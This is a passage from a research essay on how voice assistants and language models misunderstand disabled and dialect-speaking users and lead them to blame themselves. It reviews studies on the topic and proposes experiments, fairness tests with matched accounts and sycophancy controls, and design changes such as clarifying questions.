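When older voice assistants failed, users could often tell. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put smart speakers running Amazon's Alexa in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks and recorded what people said during and just after each exchange. Of 2,552 requests, 632 failed, and the next attempt fixed only about a quarter of these. In about 80 per cent of the failures, users showed they had noticed by reacting aloud or trying again. One man who asked about Joe Biden's family and heard about a virus instead clearly didn't blame himself, because he congratulated Alexa on "answering a question I did not ask you".

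In the other 20 per cent, people may have noticed and said nothing, or they may have believed a wrong answer. The second risk applies to Noreen's summary. A language model can turn a misunderstanding into a plausible paragraph where the old Alexa would often have said it didn't know, so users probably notice fewer of the language model's mistakes. The study has too little data to confirm this, because participants used a version built on ChatGPT for only 64 exchanges.

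For users to blame themselves, a reply has to be wrong enough for them to notice but sensible enough to make the assistant look competent. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of case. It draws on interviews with 12 voice assistant users, 199 examples of failures collected from 107 people, and a survey. People tended to blame themselves when their request had two reasonable meanings and the assistant answered the one they hadn't intended. They also forgave these failures more easily than those where the assistant kept listening after they had finished speaking.

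"Was before though" is ambiguous in this way. If Noreen decides that the misreading was her fault, she may keep trusting what the assistant says about her dizziness. But Baughan and colleagues studied users in general, who often stopped using the assistant for a task after a failure and then went back to it. Their findings don't show how people react when an assistant misreads them every day.

### Knowing the system is flawed and blaming oneself anyway

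The most detailed accounts of self-blame come from speakers of minority dialects. Between July 2023 and August 2025, Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked people in four parts of the United States about their experiences with speech recognition. They recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of the 215 who belonged to the communities they wanted to study and had nearly finished the questionnaire. The 86 participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, and the 61 on the Gulf Coast included Black people and speakers of French Creole. The 43 in Miami Beach were Caribbean Hispanic, Black Caribbean or African American, and the 25 in Tucson were mostly Native American. Some answered an interviewer and others filled in the questions online. These are the percentages who reported each experience:

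| Experience | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that excludes their culture or ethnicity | 44.2 | 52.5 | 62.8 | 72.0 |
| Feeling self-conscious about their speech | 17.4 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 44.0 |
| Repeating themselves | 87.2 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Imitating the assistant's way of speaking | 16.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 28.0 |
| Giving up on the technology | 47.7 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 80.0 |

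Liang and Wassink conclude that people can know a system was not built for them and still feel that its failures are their own. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said of such technology that "this is not something that was made for me", but still thinks "what am I doing wrong" when a device fails. Someone in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

The Tucson speaker's account differs slightly from the paradox the paper describes. This person also said that the thought of something being wrong with the device never enters their mind. They may therefore realize only later, on reflection, that the system is at fault, which may do little to prevent self-blame at the moment of failure.

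The paper reports that the Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on, which fits their low rate of giving up. But people in Tucson felt self-conscious most often and also gave up most often, so feeling bad about one's speech doesn't reliably keep people using a faulty product. The paper doesn't count how many people blamed themselves. The study also had no speakers of mainstream American English for comparison, so it can't show that speakers of minority dialects blame themselves more than other people do.

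### Cause and fault

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users of voice technology keep a video diary for two weeks. When the researchers asked what had caused the errors, most participants blamed the technology. Nine said that its makers hadn't designed it for accents or slang, and six said that it didn't understand them or their speech patterns. Only five, or 17 per cent, blamed how they had spoken.

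This is surprisingly few, given that the researchers had selected people who already believed their way of speaking caused errors. Participants probably distinguished cause from fault. A woman can believe that her accent causes the errors and still hold the company responsible for not allowing for it. Researchers who asked only whether errors happen because of how she speaks would wrongly count her as blaming herself. Mengesha and colleagues overlook this distinction when they conclude that African Americans "attribute errors to their race rather than the system", a conclusion that doesn't match their own count.

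Self-blame also occurs in studies that did not select participants for how they speak. *A Voice App Design for Heart Failure Self-management* reports that patients often felt at fault when a voice app misheard them or stopped working, especially in the first week. One assumed, "I'm not speaking clearly or loudly enough". Another said of the early frustration, "that was all me". Some self-blame may therefore be an ordinary reaction to an unfamiliar device and fade with practice. A study of disabled users would need a comparison group to show that their self-blame goes beyond this reaction.

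### What errors do to self-esteem

Only a controlled experiment can show that an assistant's errors change how people feel about themselves. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports one with 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. The researchers told participants that they were testing a new assistant, but a researcher on the video call chose each reply and a speech generator read it out. Half the participants in each racial group received five wrong replies out of 14, roughly the error rate that earlier research had found for Black speakers, and the other half received one. The researchers fixed the errors in advance, so participants' speech could not have caused them.

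Afterwards, the participants filled in standard questionnaires about mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem. Black participants who had received more than one error were more self-conscious, felt fewer positive emotions and had lower self-esteem than Black participants who had received only one. White participants' self-esteem also fell, but by less, and the errors made little difference to them on most other measures.

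This is good evidence that the same errors can hurt one group more than another. It is weaker evidence of self-blame, because none of the questionnaires had a question about who caused the errors, and people can feel worse about themselves after an insult they know they didn't deserve. Black participants also rated the assistant lower when it made more mistakes (4.46 on average, compared with 5.30), so they seem to have held it at least partly responsible.

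The experiment also provides little evidence about fluent replies. In three of the five errors, the assistant said it hadn't understood. In the other two, it confidently did the wrong thing, playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and setting a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, Wenzel suggests that the effect was larger for Black participants because they experience miscommunication and racism more often, and these experiences build up. If that is right, people who stutter should react similarly, since listeners often interrupt them or finish their sentences. But long experience might instead teach people to expect errors and be less bothered by them. The study measured reactions only once, right after a short session.

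### Saying less and imitating standard speech

People often change how they speak without blaming themselves. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of the 30 participants had changed their speech for voice technology, and at least 23 of them did so without blaming the errors on how they spoke. They did it because it worked. One of Liang and Wassink's participants on the Gulf Coast puts on a "white voice" for Apple's Siri to get a quick result. This is extra work that other users don't have to do, but people can do it without losing confidence.

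Some disabled people may benefit from adapting their speech. People with Parkinson's disease report speaking more slowly, loudly and clearly to smart speakers, and *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* suggests that this could support speech therapy.

Other adaptations are harder to judge. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome who used the assistant for nine months, usually 600 to 850 times a month. The user needed fewer repeated attempts over time and showed no sign of giving up. The study separated requests that Alexa fulfilled as first intended from those that worked only after the user simplified them. A company that counted every completed command as a success could not tell from those counts whether a user had learned to ask for less or the assistant had become better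 at interpreting their requests.

The best evidence that disabled speakers leave things out comes from conversations with people. Maras, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, showed a two-minute film of a fight to 26 people who stutter and 41 who don't, then interviewed them about it. When asked for everything they remembered, those who stutter gave an average of 38 correct details and the others gave 47. When the interviewer then asked follow-up questions about what they had said, the averages were 30 and 29. Both groups' first accounts were about 93 per cent accurate.

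The people who stutter seem to have remembered the events well but said less about them at first. Several explained that they had cut answers short or swapped words to avoid stuttering. One said that when the words change, "the essence of the story is lost". Monitoring one's speech while trying to remember may also leave less attention for the details. The groups also differed in age and sex, so stuttering may not explain the whole gap. Still, an assistant that summarised the first account without asking questions would miss more of what these speakers knew than of what the other group knew.

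People with aphasia describe something similar. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) reports that participants often suppress their needs by simplifying their messages, and that trouble in conversation lowered two participants' self-esteem. These conversations were also with people, so they can't show whether an assistant would ease or worsen the problem.

### How far the findings apply to disabled users

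In this research, only the reports from Mentra's job-seekers cover whom people with communication disabilities blame when an assistant fails. The findings about dialect speakers, though not the percentages, can reasonably be applied to them as a hypothesis, because speech recognisers fail both groups partly for lack of suitable training data, and people in both groups know listeners who judge them by how they talk.

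Being misheard because of a disability differs from being misheard because of language or dialect in ways that could raise or lower self-blame. A Navajo speaker may have relatives whom the device also mishears, but someone who stutters may be the only person in the family who does. Teachers and clinicians may also have told a disabled person for years that the problem lies in her speech. But a diagnosis gives her an explanation that isn't a personal failing. Many dialect speakers can switch to a more standard variety, whereas someone with severe dysarthria usually can't, so she has to say less or give up.

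*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct evidence about stuttering, a survey of 61 Americans by researchers at Apple. Of the 57 whom voice assistants had cut off, 44 explained that they had paused or blocked and the system had treated this as the end of their speech. This explanation mentions the stutter but describes a mistake by the system, so it counts against widespread self-blame, though the survey did not ask about fault.

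Some of the written answers are less reassuring. One person gets nervous before using speech recognition, thinking, "I have to speak without stuttering for it to work". Another said that interruptions make them feel they have to rush, "which makes my speech worse". In this case, the time pressure caused by one failure makes another more likely, whether or not the person feels at fault. Twenty-seven respondents had devices that let them hold down a button until they finished speaking. All of them found this useful, and some said it stopped them feeling rushed or worried.

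Stuttering can also damage people's confidence without making them blame themselves. In *Communicative practices and perceptions towards stuttering people in South Africa*, one man said that people associate stuttering with being dumb, "and that affects my confidence". But everyone interviewed thought other people's attitudes were a bigger barrier than the stutter.

There is less evidence for other conditions. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a review of voice technology for dysarthria and related difficulties, found only five studies that met its criteria. For *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury*, Hu, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) gave nine adults with brain injuries an Alexa speaker for four weeks and interviewed them every week. They set out to study how participants used the speaker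 and what obstacles they met, not whom they blamed for problems. Nobody appears to have asked people with dysarthria or aphasia whom they blame.

### Assistants that ease self-blame

Some evidence suggests that assistants can instead help users blame themselves less. In a study presented at CHI 2025, a human-computer interaction conference, autistic adults found language models useful for reframing negative self-talk. For example, a user who thinks "I always explain things badly" could ask an assistant to help her question that thought, and might come to see herself more fairly.

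This evidence concerns self-criticism that people bring to an assistant, so it doesn't refute the worry about self-criticism that the assistant's mistakes cause. It does show that the overall effect could be positive. An assistant might talk Callum out of a harsh judgement of himself on Monday and make his email blander on Tuesday, and counting only the email would misrepresent its effect on his confidence.

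Talking to a machine can also be easier. Some people Lea and colleagues surveyed said they stutter less when no one else is there, and one said they usually stutter "in high anxiety situations not when I'm by myself". Someone who would leave out details when speaking to a police officer might give an assistant the full account. Autistic Reddit users have praised assistants as listeners that don't judge, which makes this more plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how much disabled people tell an assistant about an event with how much they tell a person about the same event.

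### What the theories of silencing add

Fricker argues that people whom others persistently doubt may lose confidence in their beliefs. Since knowing something requires some confidence in it, they can also lose knowledge. If the summary made Noreen wonder whether she had the order wrong, she would have lost something she knew, even though her memory was accurate.

Self-blame threatens a user's knowledge when she thinks she remembered something wrongly, but not when she thinks she only explained it badly. In the study by Maras and colleagues, participants who stutter consistently said that their memory of the film was fine but that they had difficulty describing it. But one of them said she "would feel useless in a real-life crime investigation", so doubts about speaking can also affect how a person sees herself as a witness. The research on assistants measures self-esteem and self-consciousness,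 neither of which shows whether users have begun to doubt what they know.

Dotson uses "testimonial smothering" for cases where people hold back what they expect a hearer not to take in. In these cases, the speaker has something risky to say, the hearer seems unable to understand it, and that inability appears to come from harmful ignorance. A witness who said "it's better to not speak" than to get into more problems comes much closer to meeting these conditions than someone who shortens a request for music, which doesn't qualify because little is at stake.

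The interviewer in that study gave witnesses no obvious reason to hold back. When 150 mock jurors each watched one of the recorded accounts, they rated people who stutter 7.6 out of 10 for trustworthiness and the other witnesses 7.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The witnesses' fears probably came from earlier experiences with other listeners. People may therefore hold back from a fair listener because earlier ones were unfair, and even an assistant that treated every communication style equally could receive shortened accounts.

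*Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* describes cases in which speakers' testimony gets worse because they lose trust in themselves. An assistant could also worsen the testimony of someone who never doubts her memory. Suppose Noreen decides to be brief next time and types, "dizzy on new tablets, dose went up." She has now given the account that the assistant had wrongly assumed, and a developer who compared the assistant's summary with her message would find no error.

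### An experiment on the whole chain

No study appears to have examined what disabled users say after an assistant fails, but existing studies supply most of the methods for doing so. In a new study, participants could watch a short film in which a man stumbles before someone pushes him, then describe it to what they believe is an assistant. People who stutter would speak, autistic people and people with ADHD would type, and people with mild aphasia could choose either. Non-disabled people would do the same tasks for comparison.

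As in the experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, a researcher would control the replies. A third of participants, chosen at random, would receive an accurate summary. Another third would receive an equally polished summary that wrongly puts the push before the stumble. The rest would receive the same inaccurate summary with a note that the assistant may have the order wrong. Independent readers would check that each participant's account had made the order clear, since otherwise self-blame might be justified.

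Participants would then say whether the summary matched what they meant, which would show whether a fluent reply hides the mistake. In separate questions, they would say what caused any error and whose fault it was. Because these questions can suggest that someone is at fault, half the participants should answer them only at the end. All participants would also rate how sure they are that the stumble came first, to test Fricker's claim about lost confidence.

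Next, they would describe a second film. Researchers would count the correct details, then ask follow-up questions to find out what people had remembered but left out. Self-blame is only one possible reason for a shorter account, so before the second film, researchers would tell a random half of those who had received a wrong summary that their account was clear and that this assistant often confuses the order of events. This would remove the reason for self-blame without suggesting that the assistant will do better next time. If this half gives fuller accounts than the other, self-blame was probably holding people back. If both halves say equally little, the reason may be that they expect another failure.

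The experiment would need to be fairly large. In the study by Maras and colleagues, the gap in first accounts was 0.55 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two conditions, each condition needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.55² ≈ 52 people.

Showing that an error affects disabled people more than others, by that same amount, takes about twice as many participants in each condition. Recruiting that many is realistic for people who stutter but difficult for people with aphasia, who might each have to take part in several conditions.

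The study would also deceive people about something that may already hurt them. Disabled people should help design it, as the British charity STAMMA did for the research on witnesses who stutter. Before participants leave, they should all see their own account beside the summary they received and learn that the researchers had decided in advance whether the summary would contain an error.

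## How to test an assistant for these wrongs

A test of the assistant fixes in advance what people tell it and studies its replies, whereas the experiment on self-blame would fix the replies and study the people who read them. Nobody appears to have run such a test on accounts by disabled writers, but researchers have tried most of its parts on other groups. A good test would also show whether the assistant missed a fact such as Noreen's, misread it or gave it too little weight, since only the last could be a credibility deficit.

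### Two versions of one account

The closest precedent is a study of dialect. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems in their dialect. The speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and non-speakers checked that all numbers and conditions were unchanged. GPT-4o solved 83.2 per cent of the standard versions but only 71.6 per cent of the dialect ones. For o1, a model trained to reason at length, the drop was smaller, from 89.2 to 86.6 per cent. These models are old, but the method is still sound. Automated changes to the standard text lowered scores less than the human rewrites did, so a test that uses a program to add fragments to tidy text may understate the problem.

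To test how an assistant responds to people like Noreen, researchers should start by paying disabled writers to describe, in their usual way, something that happened to them where good advice depends on one fact. Before seeing any reply, each writer would identify that fact and explain what she meant by it. A researcher would then draft a linear version, with full sentences and the events in order, and the writer would correct it until both versions contained the same facts. Noreen's last message might become "I was dizzy before the doctor raised the dose, though." The linear version shouldn't add that the dose can't be to blame, because she didn't write that.

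Automatic checks can't replace the writer's approval. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), GPT-4 converted dialect versions of questions back into standard English, and 93.7 per cent of the pairs showed no difference in meaning. At that rate, about 13 of 200 pairs would differ in meaning, which is enough to distort the result badly.

A third version could keep the writer's own sentences but put them in the order of events. If the model does well on this version and badly on the original, the order caused the poor performance, not the fragments. No version should mention a diagnosis, since the experiment would then test the effect of disclosure, as Wohn and colleagues and NDBench do.

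The writers would be sharing private stories, often about their health. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem with unpublished fiction in *Reading Subtext*. They warned the writers that AI companies might store their stories or train on them, and asked the companies not to, using the companies' own forms and settings. In *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research*, May, Hassan and colleagues (2025) warn that recruitment can overburden some participants and still fail to represent a community's diversity. A study that recruited only through online forms would probably miss people with severe aphasia, who might need a visit and several short sessions.

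### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Researchers have 200 pairs of accounts and ask a model for advice on each version in a separate conversation. Clinicians then judge whether each reply acts on the key fact, without knowing which version the model received. A reply that acts on the fact but suggests checking it still passes.

| | Acts on the fact in the non-linear version | Does not | Total |
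|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the fact in the linear version** | 158 | 26 | 184 |
| **Does not** | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| **Total** | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The model succeeds on 92 per cent of the linear versions and 81 per cent of the non-linear ones. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues also used, shows whether chance could easily explain the gap. It ignores the 170 pairs in which both versions succeeded or both failed. If form made no difference, the other 30 should split about evenly, but they split 26 to 4. With the usual correction for small counts, the statistic is

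(|26 − 4| − 1)² ÷ (26 + 4) = 441 ÷ 30 = 14.7.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 14.7 about one time in 8,000. The gap of 11 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16 points. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If 40 writers supplied five accounts each, the analysis would have to allow for similarities between accounts by the same writer.

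Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, as the four pairs that went the other way illustrate. Some of the 26 failures are probably random too. Running every version ten times would show which accounts the model regularly gets wrong.

### Locating the failure

To find out what happened in the 26 pairs, researchers would ask the model to list everything the writer reported and when it happened, without mentioning the key fact themselves. Suppose the list omits the fact in 15 cases, gets it wrong in 7 and states it correctly in 4. The model apparently lost the fact in the 15 cases and misread it in the 7. It seems to have understood the writer but given her word too little weight only in the remaining 4.

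This sorting is imperfect. Even an open request makes the model process the account again, so it may list a fact that played no part in its advice, which would make the case look like underweighting. The model may also change its list to fit the advice it has just given, which would make underweighting look like misreading. Researchers could also ask for the list in a fresh conversation, before any advice, and see whether the cases are sorted the same way.

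A further check distinguishes more directly between failing to understand the writer and failing to believe her. She adds one plain sentence to her original messages, such as "I mean the dizziness started before the dose went up," and leaves the rest unchanged. If the advice improves, the model had probably failed to understand her. If the model still blames the dose, though it didn't when the whole account was linear, it is probably giving her word less weight because of her style.

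Four cases in 200 would be weak evidence. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, and four pairs went the other way, so random variation could explain all four cases. Repeated runs might show whether it does, but Hummel would still ask for evidence that the discount was unwarranted and came from prejudice or something comparable. The other 22 cases matter too, because those writers also received worse advice, but trusting them more would not improve it.

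### Controls for believing everything

Every account in these pairs is true, so a sycophantic model that accepted every statement could do very well on them. The test therefore also needs false accounts, in both linear and non-linear versions. Writers could change the key fact in one of their own accounts and include something that contradicts it. For example, Noreen might say that the dizziness came first but paste in a text to her daughter, dated a week after the increase, in which she wrote that she had never been dizzy before that day. A good reply would point out the conflict and ask about it.

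Researchers can compute a simple score by subtracting the share of false accounts a model accepts from the share of true accounts it acts on. A credulous model that acts on 98 per cent of the true accounts and accepts 95 per cent of the false ones would score 3 points, while a model with rates of 81 and 15 per cent would score 66. Researchers should calculate the score separately for each form of account. A model that caught contradictions in fragmentary accounts but missed them in tidy ones would be giving tidy writers a credibility excess.

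The false accounts need a visible contradiction because wording is a poor guide to honesty. Models in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) told truth from lies 54.6 per cent of the time, about as well as people do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasons models gave for such judgements. In transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness for 16 speakers. It called all of them deceptive and was wrong about 11. One truthful speaker had only said "that whole reason" without explaining what the reason was. The models also often treated "um" and "uh" as signs of lying.

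These results make it plausible that hesitant or fragmentary speech could lower someone's credibility, but the researchers had asked the models to look for lies. With simple prompts, the models in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tended to judge people truthful. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, the share of statements judged true ranged from 32.2 to 88.1 per cent, depending on the theory of deception involved. A test of an assistant should therefore ask for advice, as a user would, rather than ask whether the writer is telling the truth.

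### Whether the writer recognises her account

A model can act on the key fact in an account and still lose detail from the rest, and the writer is the best judge of what is missing. Subbiah and colleagues show how to collect such judgements. They had nine writers assess summaries of 25 of their own stories, some told out of chronological order. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 produced the summaries. The writers rated each one from 1 to 4 for accuracy, coverage, readability and interpretation, and most also marked individual errors. Each model misrepresented something in more than half of its summaries. Language models also rated the summaries, but their scores did not match the writers' well.

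Several of the error categories would carry over, including mistakes about why something happened, which is the error in Noreen's summary. Disabled writers could also mark phrases they would not want changed and say whether they would let the restatement go out under their name. Writers can judge a restatement too generously, especially if they think the assistant's English is better than theirs. To check their judgments, other readers could see either the original or the restatement and say what they would do next. If the two groups would act differently, the restatement has lost something important, even if the writer likes it.

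Researchers can also measure a model's preference for standard wording directly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses matched sentences in African American English and standard English, which three native speakers of the dialect helped to validate. All six models favoured the standard version even when the user was writing in African American English. A similar test could pair "stimming is how I listen" with a clinical paraphrase. It would show any tendency to prefer wording that loses some of the original meaning, but the writers would still have to say which losses matter.

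### Whether the assistant asks or guesses

Noreen sent six messages, and the deciding fact was in the last, so an assistant that explained her dizziness after the fifth would have been guessing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) offers a way to score whether a model waits for enough information before answering. Its conversations reveal the facts of a task one message at a time, in random order, and a rule labels whether there is enough information to answer at each point. In about a fifth of the conversations, enough information arrives early, so a model can't pass just by waiting for the end. The tasks are arithmetic, short programs and simple descriptions, where it is easier to define what counts as enough information than it is for a health problem.

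Asking a clarifying question helps only if the model then uses the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates asking from using the answer, and finds that the main limit is how well models respond after clarification. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a test loop in which a second model classifies each reply as a question or a final answer, and supplies more information when the reply is a question. In a test with disabled writers, that information should come from the writers themselves, or at least from answers they have approved.

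Asking too many questions is also a fault. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one point for finding the user's intended meaning, then subtracts for the length of its messages and for unhelpful exchanges. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74 per cent of the time but averaged 4.1 rounds of questions, while GPT-4.1 managed 79 per cent with 1.2 rounds. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed almost twice as many rounds and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 77 per cent.

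This score would need two changes for atypical communicators. It deducts points for the assistant's words but not for the user's, although a short answer can take some AAC users minutes to type. It also deducts points when the user's reply is uncertain or off topic, so an assistant can lose points because of how a person talks, even if it asked a sensible question. A fairer test would report success separately from the time and effort each user had to spend. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

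### Who decides what an account means

The test needs several kinds of judge. Clinicians can say what it means medically if dizziness began before a dose was increased, but the writer has to say whether that is what she meant. She should record her meaning before she sees the assistant's version, since a fluent misreading might make her doubt what she meant.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, especially if they all lack the same experience. In research on stuttered speech, for example, trained annotators, apparently none of whom stuttered, labelled the disfluencies in Sep-28k, a widely used collection of short podcast clips. Two researchers who stutter later re-examined 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them, even though they had given priority to clips on which the original annotators agreed unanimously. In 288 clips, the original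 annotators had marked a prolonged sound where the two researchers did not, while the reverse was true in only 35. Many of the supposed stutters were ordinary pauses or a drawn-out "um".

In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) designed new guidelines with people who stutter and speech therapists. When annotations differed, the participants who stutter spoke first. One explained that a speaker who seemed to be stretching a sound was actually blocked, and compared this to bumping repeatedly against a jammed door. Four speakers then reviewed the labels on their own recordings. One of them, Tatianna, said an annotator had reasonably heard repetitions, but she knew that her blocks sound like that.

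Even with lived experience of stuttering, two people replayed the same clip and disagreed about whether it contained a brief block. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers examine labels one by one instead of settling them by majority vote, and that they allow more than one reading. In a test of assistants, a writer might likewise say that her message was ambiguous even to her. Researchers could then accept any reading she considers fair, or count a clarifying question as the right response.

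The guidelines come from a small group with unusual technical knowledge, and Tang and colleagues say the guidelines probably underrepresent people with multiple disabilities. They were also written for labelling sounds, which differs from judging advice. But asking speakers to check interpretations of their own words applies directly here.

Communities can also help judge tone. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) bases its standard on what disabled people could reasonably consider ableist, but does not treat that standard as a fixed truth. A language model helped condense their answers, which the paper acknowledges has drawbacks. The paper expresses a hope to pay disabled people to guide or do that work in future.

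### Why a model should not play the writer

Having a language model impersonate the writers would defeat the purpose of this test, though developers may be tempted to do it because recruiting people is slow and expensive. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) describes a start-up that offered user research "without the users". A model can produce a fragmentary message, but there is no author who can say what it meant. The generated messages would also probably contain the kinds of disorder that models already associate with disability and miss the kinds they handle worst.

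*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people. When a model answered as someone with impaired vision, its answers tended to be closer to sighted people's imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The models dated from 2023, and ADHD did not show such a consistent pattern. But the likely cause remains, because much of the text about disabled people that models are trained on is written by other people.

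*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate groups of four characters working together, one of them autistic. The model portrayed the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating that character. A test that used characters generated this way would measure how well an assistant handles another model's stereotype of autistic people.

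Testing with simulated users can also produce the wrong score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers completing shopping tasks with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group, missing the true success rate by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. The study did not examine disability, but a developer who relied on simulated disabled users would risk the same error.

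Simulation may be justified for narrower purposes. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) suggests using "synthetic participants" to refine psychological tests before real people take part, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be justified in pilot studies. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) uses a model to expose designers' assumptions about how people use an interface, and explicitly rejects treating the model's output as testimony. Researchers could similarly use invented accounts to find bugs in their scoring software, but should leave those accounts out of the results.

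### What an average hides

Suppose the model in the worked example goes on sale and 3 per cent of its users write non-linear accounts. Its overall success rate would be

0.97 × 92 + 0.03 × 81 ≈ 91.7 per cent.

If everyone wrote linear accounts, the overall success rate would be 92 per cent, only a third of a point higher. Yet for the 3 per cent who don't, the failure rate is 19 per cent instead of 8. An ordinary test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so it would almost certainly miss the problem. Shrinking the margin to a third of a point would take about 26,000 questions. Testing 200 matched pairs needs far fewer, but testers have to decide to look for this group.

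The *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), from OCAD University, a Canadian art and design university, warns about averages of this kind. The specification, which is not binding, addresses discrimination against outliers by AI systems that make decisions or advise the people who make them. It argues that disability matters so much here because being disabled largely means differing from a norm, and disabled people also differ from one another. Separate data on people who stutter and on autistic people do not show how a system treats an autistic person who stutters. The specification recommends deliberately testing unusual cases and recording which ones the system can't be trusted to handle.

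For systems trained to do one task, it also recommends out-of-distribution detection, in which software measures how far a new case lies from the training examples and sends distant cases to a human reviewer. This is harder with an assistant, because the company that deploys it may know little about the training data, and Noreen's short, misspelt messages may look ordinary compared with other text on the internet. The model could misunderstand her without any sign that her case was unusual.

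Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector flags 80 per cent of non-linear accounts and 10 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 240 of the 300 people with non-linear accounts and 970 others. Four out of five flags would be unnecessary, and 60 people who needed help would get none. Those it flagged correctly might have to wait for a reviewer while unflagged users got an immediate answer.

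Another method in the specification suits assistants better. A company can put the same query to the model in different forms and compare the replies. If the model blames the dose when given Noreen's messages in their original order, but not when they are sorted by date, the difference is a warning. The company doesn't need to know what was in the training data or guess whether she is disabled. The test would miss cases in which the model makes the same mistake both times, and sorting the messages could introduce new errors.

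Human reviewers need testing too, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. OCAD University suggests occasionally giving them an invented case with a known answer, without telling them which case it is. For reviewers of an assistant, that case could be an account whose deciding fact comes last, after two unrelated remarks.

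## Design changes and rules that philosophers and disability scholars support

A company whose assistant fails people like Noreen can change how the assistant replies, how developers build it, or where people have to use it. Designers and disability scholars have proposed all three kinds of change. Few of the philosophers write about products, so most of the remedies linked to them below are applications of their arguments, not their own proposals.

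Four of the changes would show up in the conversation itself. The assistant would ask before guessing, accept that a misunderstanding may be its own fault, show the user's words beside its restatement, and let her decide whether a disability she has disclosed affects its answers. To illustrate the last of these, suppose Noreen's profile now says that she is dyslexic. Her sixth message could then receive this reply:

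> You wrote: "was before though. the dizzy. before he put it up."
>
> I may have misunderstood you, so I'd like to check before I say what the cause might be. Do you mean:
>
> A. This dizziness began before the dose went up.
>
> B. You have had dizzy spells at other times in your life.
>
> C. Something else.
>
> One letter is enough. Whatever the answer, please tell your doctor or a pharmacist about the dizziness soon, and don't change your tablets before you've spoken to them.
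>
> *Your profile mentions dyslexia. This reply didn't use it. You can change that in settings.*

The reply mentions a pharmacist because Noreen said her doctor didn't listen. It gives the safety advice before she answers because the advice is sound whichever meaning she intended. If she picks A, the assistant should next ask whether the dizziness began before her first tablet, since the lower dose could also have caused it.

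### Asking before guessing

Disabled people and other users whom assistants often misunderstand have suggested that assistants ask clarifying questions. Three autistic students advised the designers of the training program described in *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025). They wanted its AI character to respond to an unclear message with "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of assuming one of them. Multicultural users of voice assistants made similar suggestions in interviews for *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024). An assistant unsure of a time could ask "10AM or 10PM?", or ask only about the word it had missed, so that users didn't have to repeat a whole sentence.

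A question is worth asking if the answer would improve the reply enough. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as

expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of replying now.

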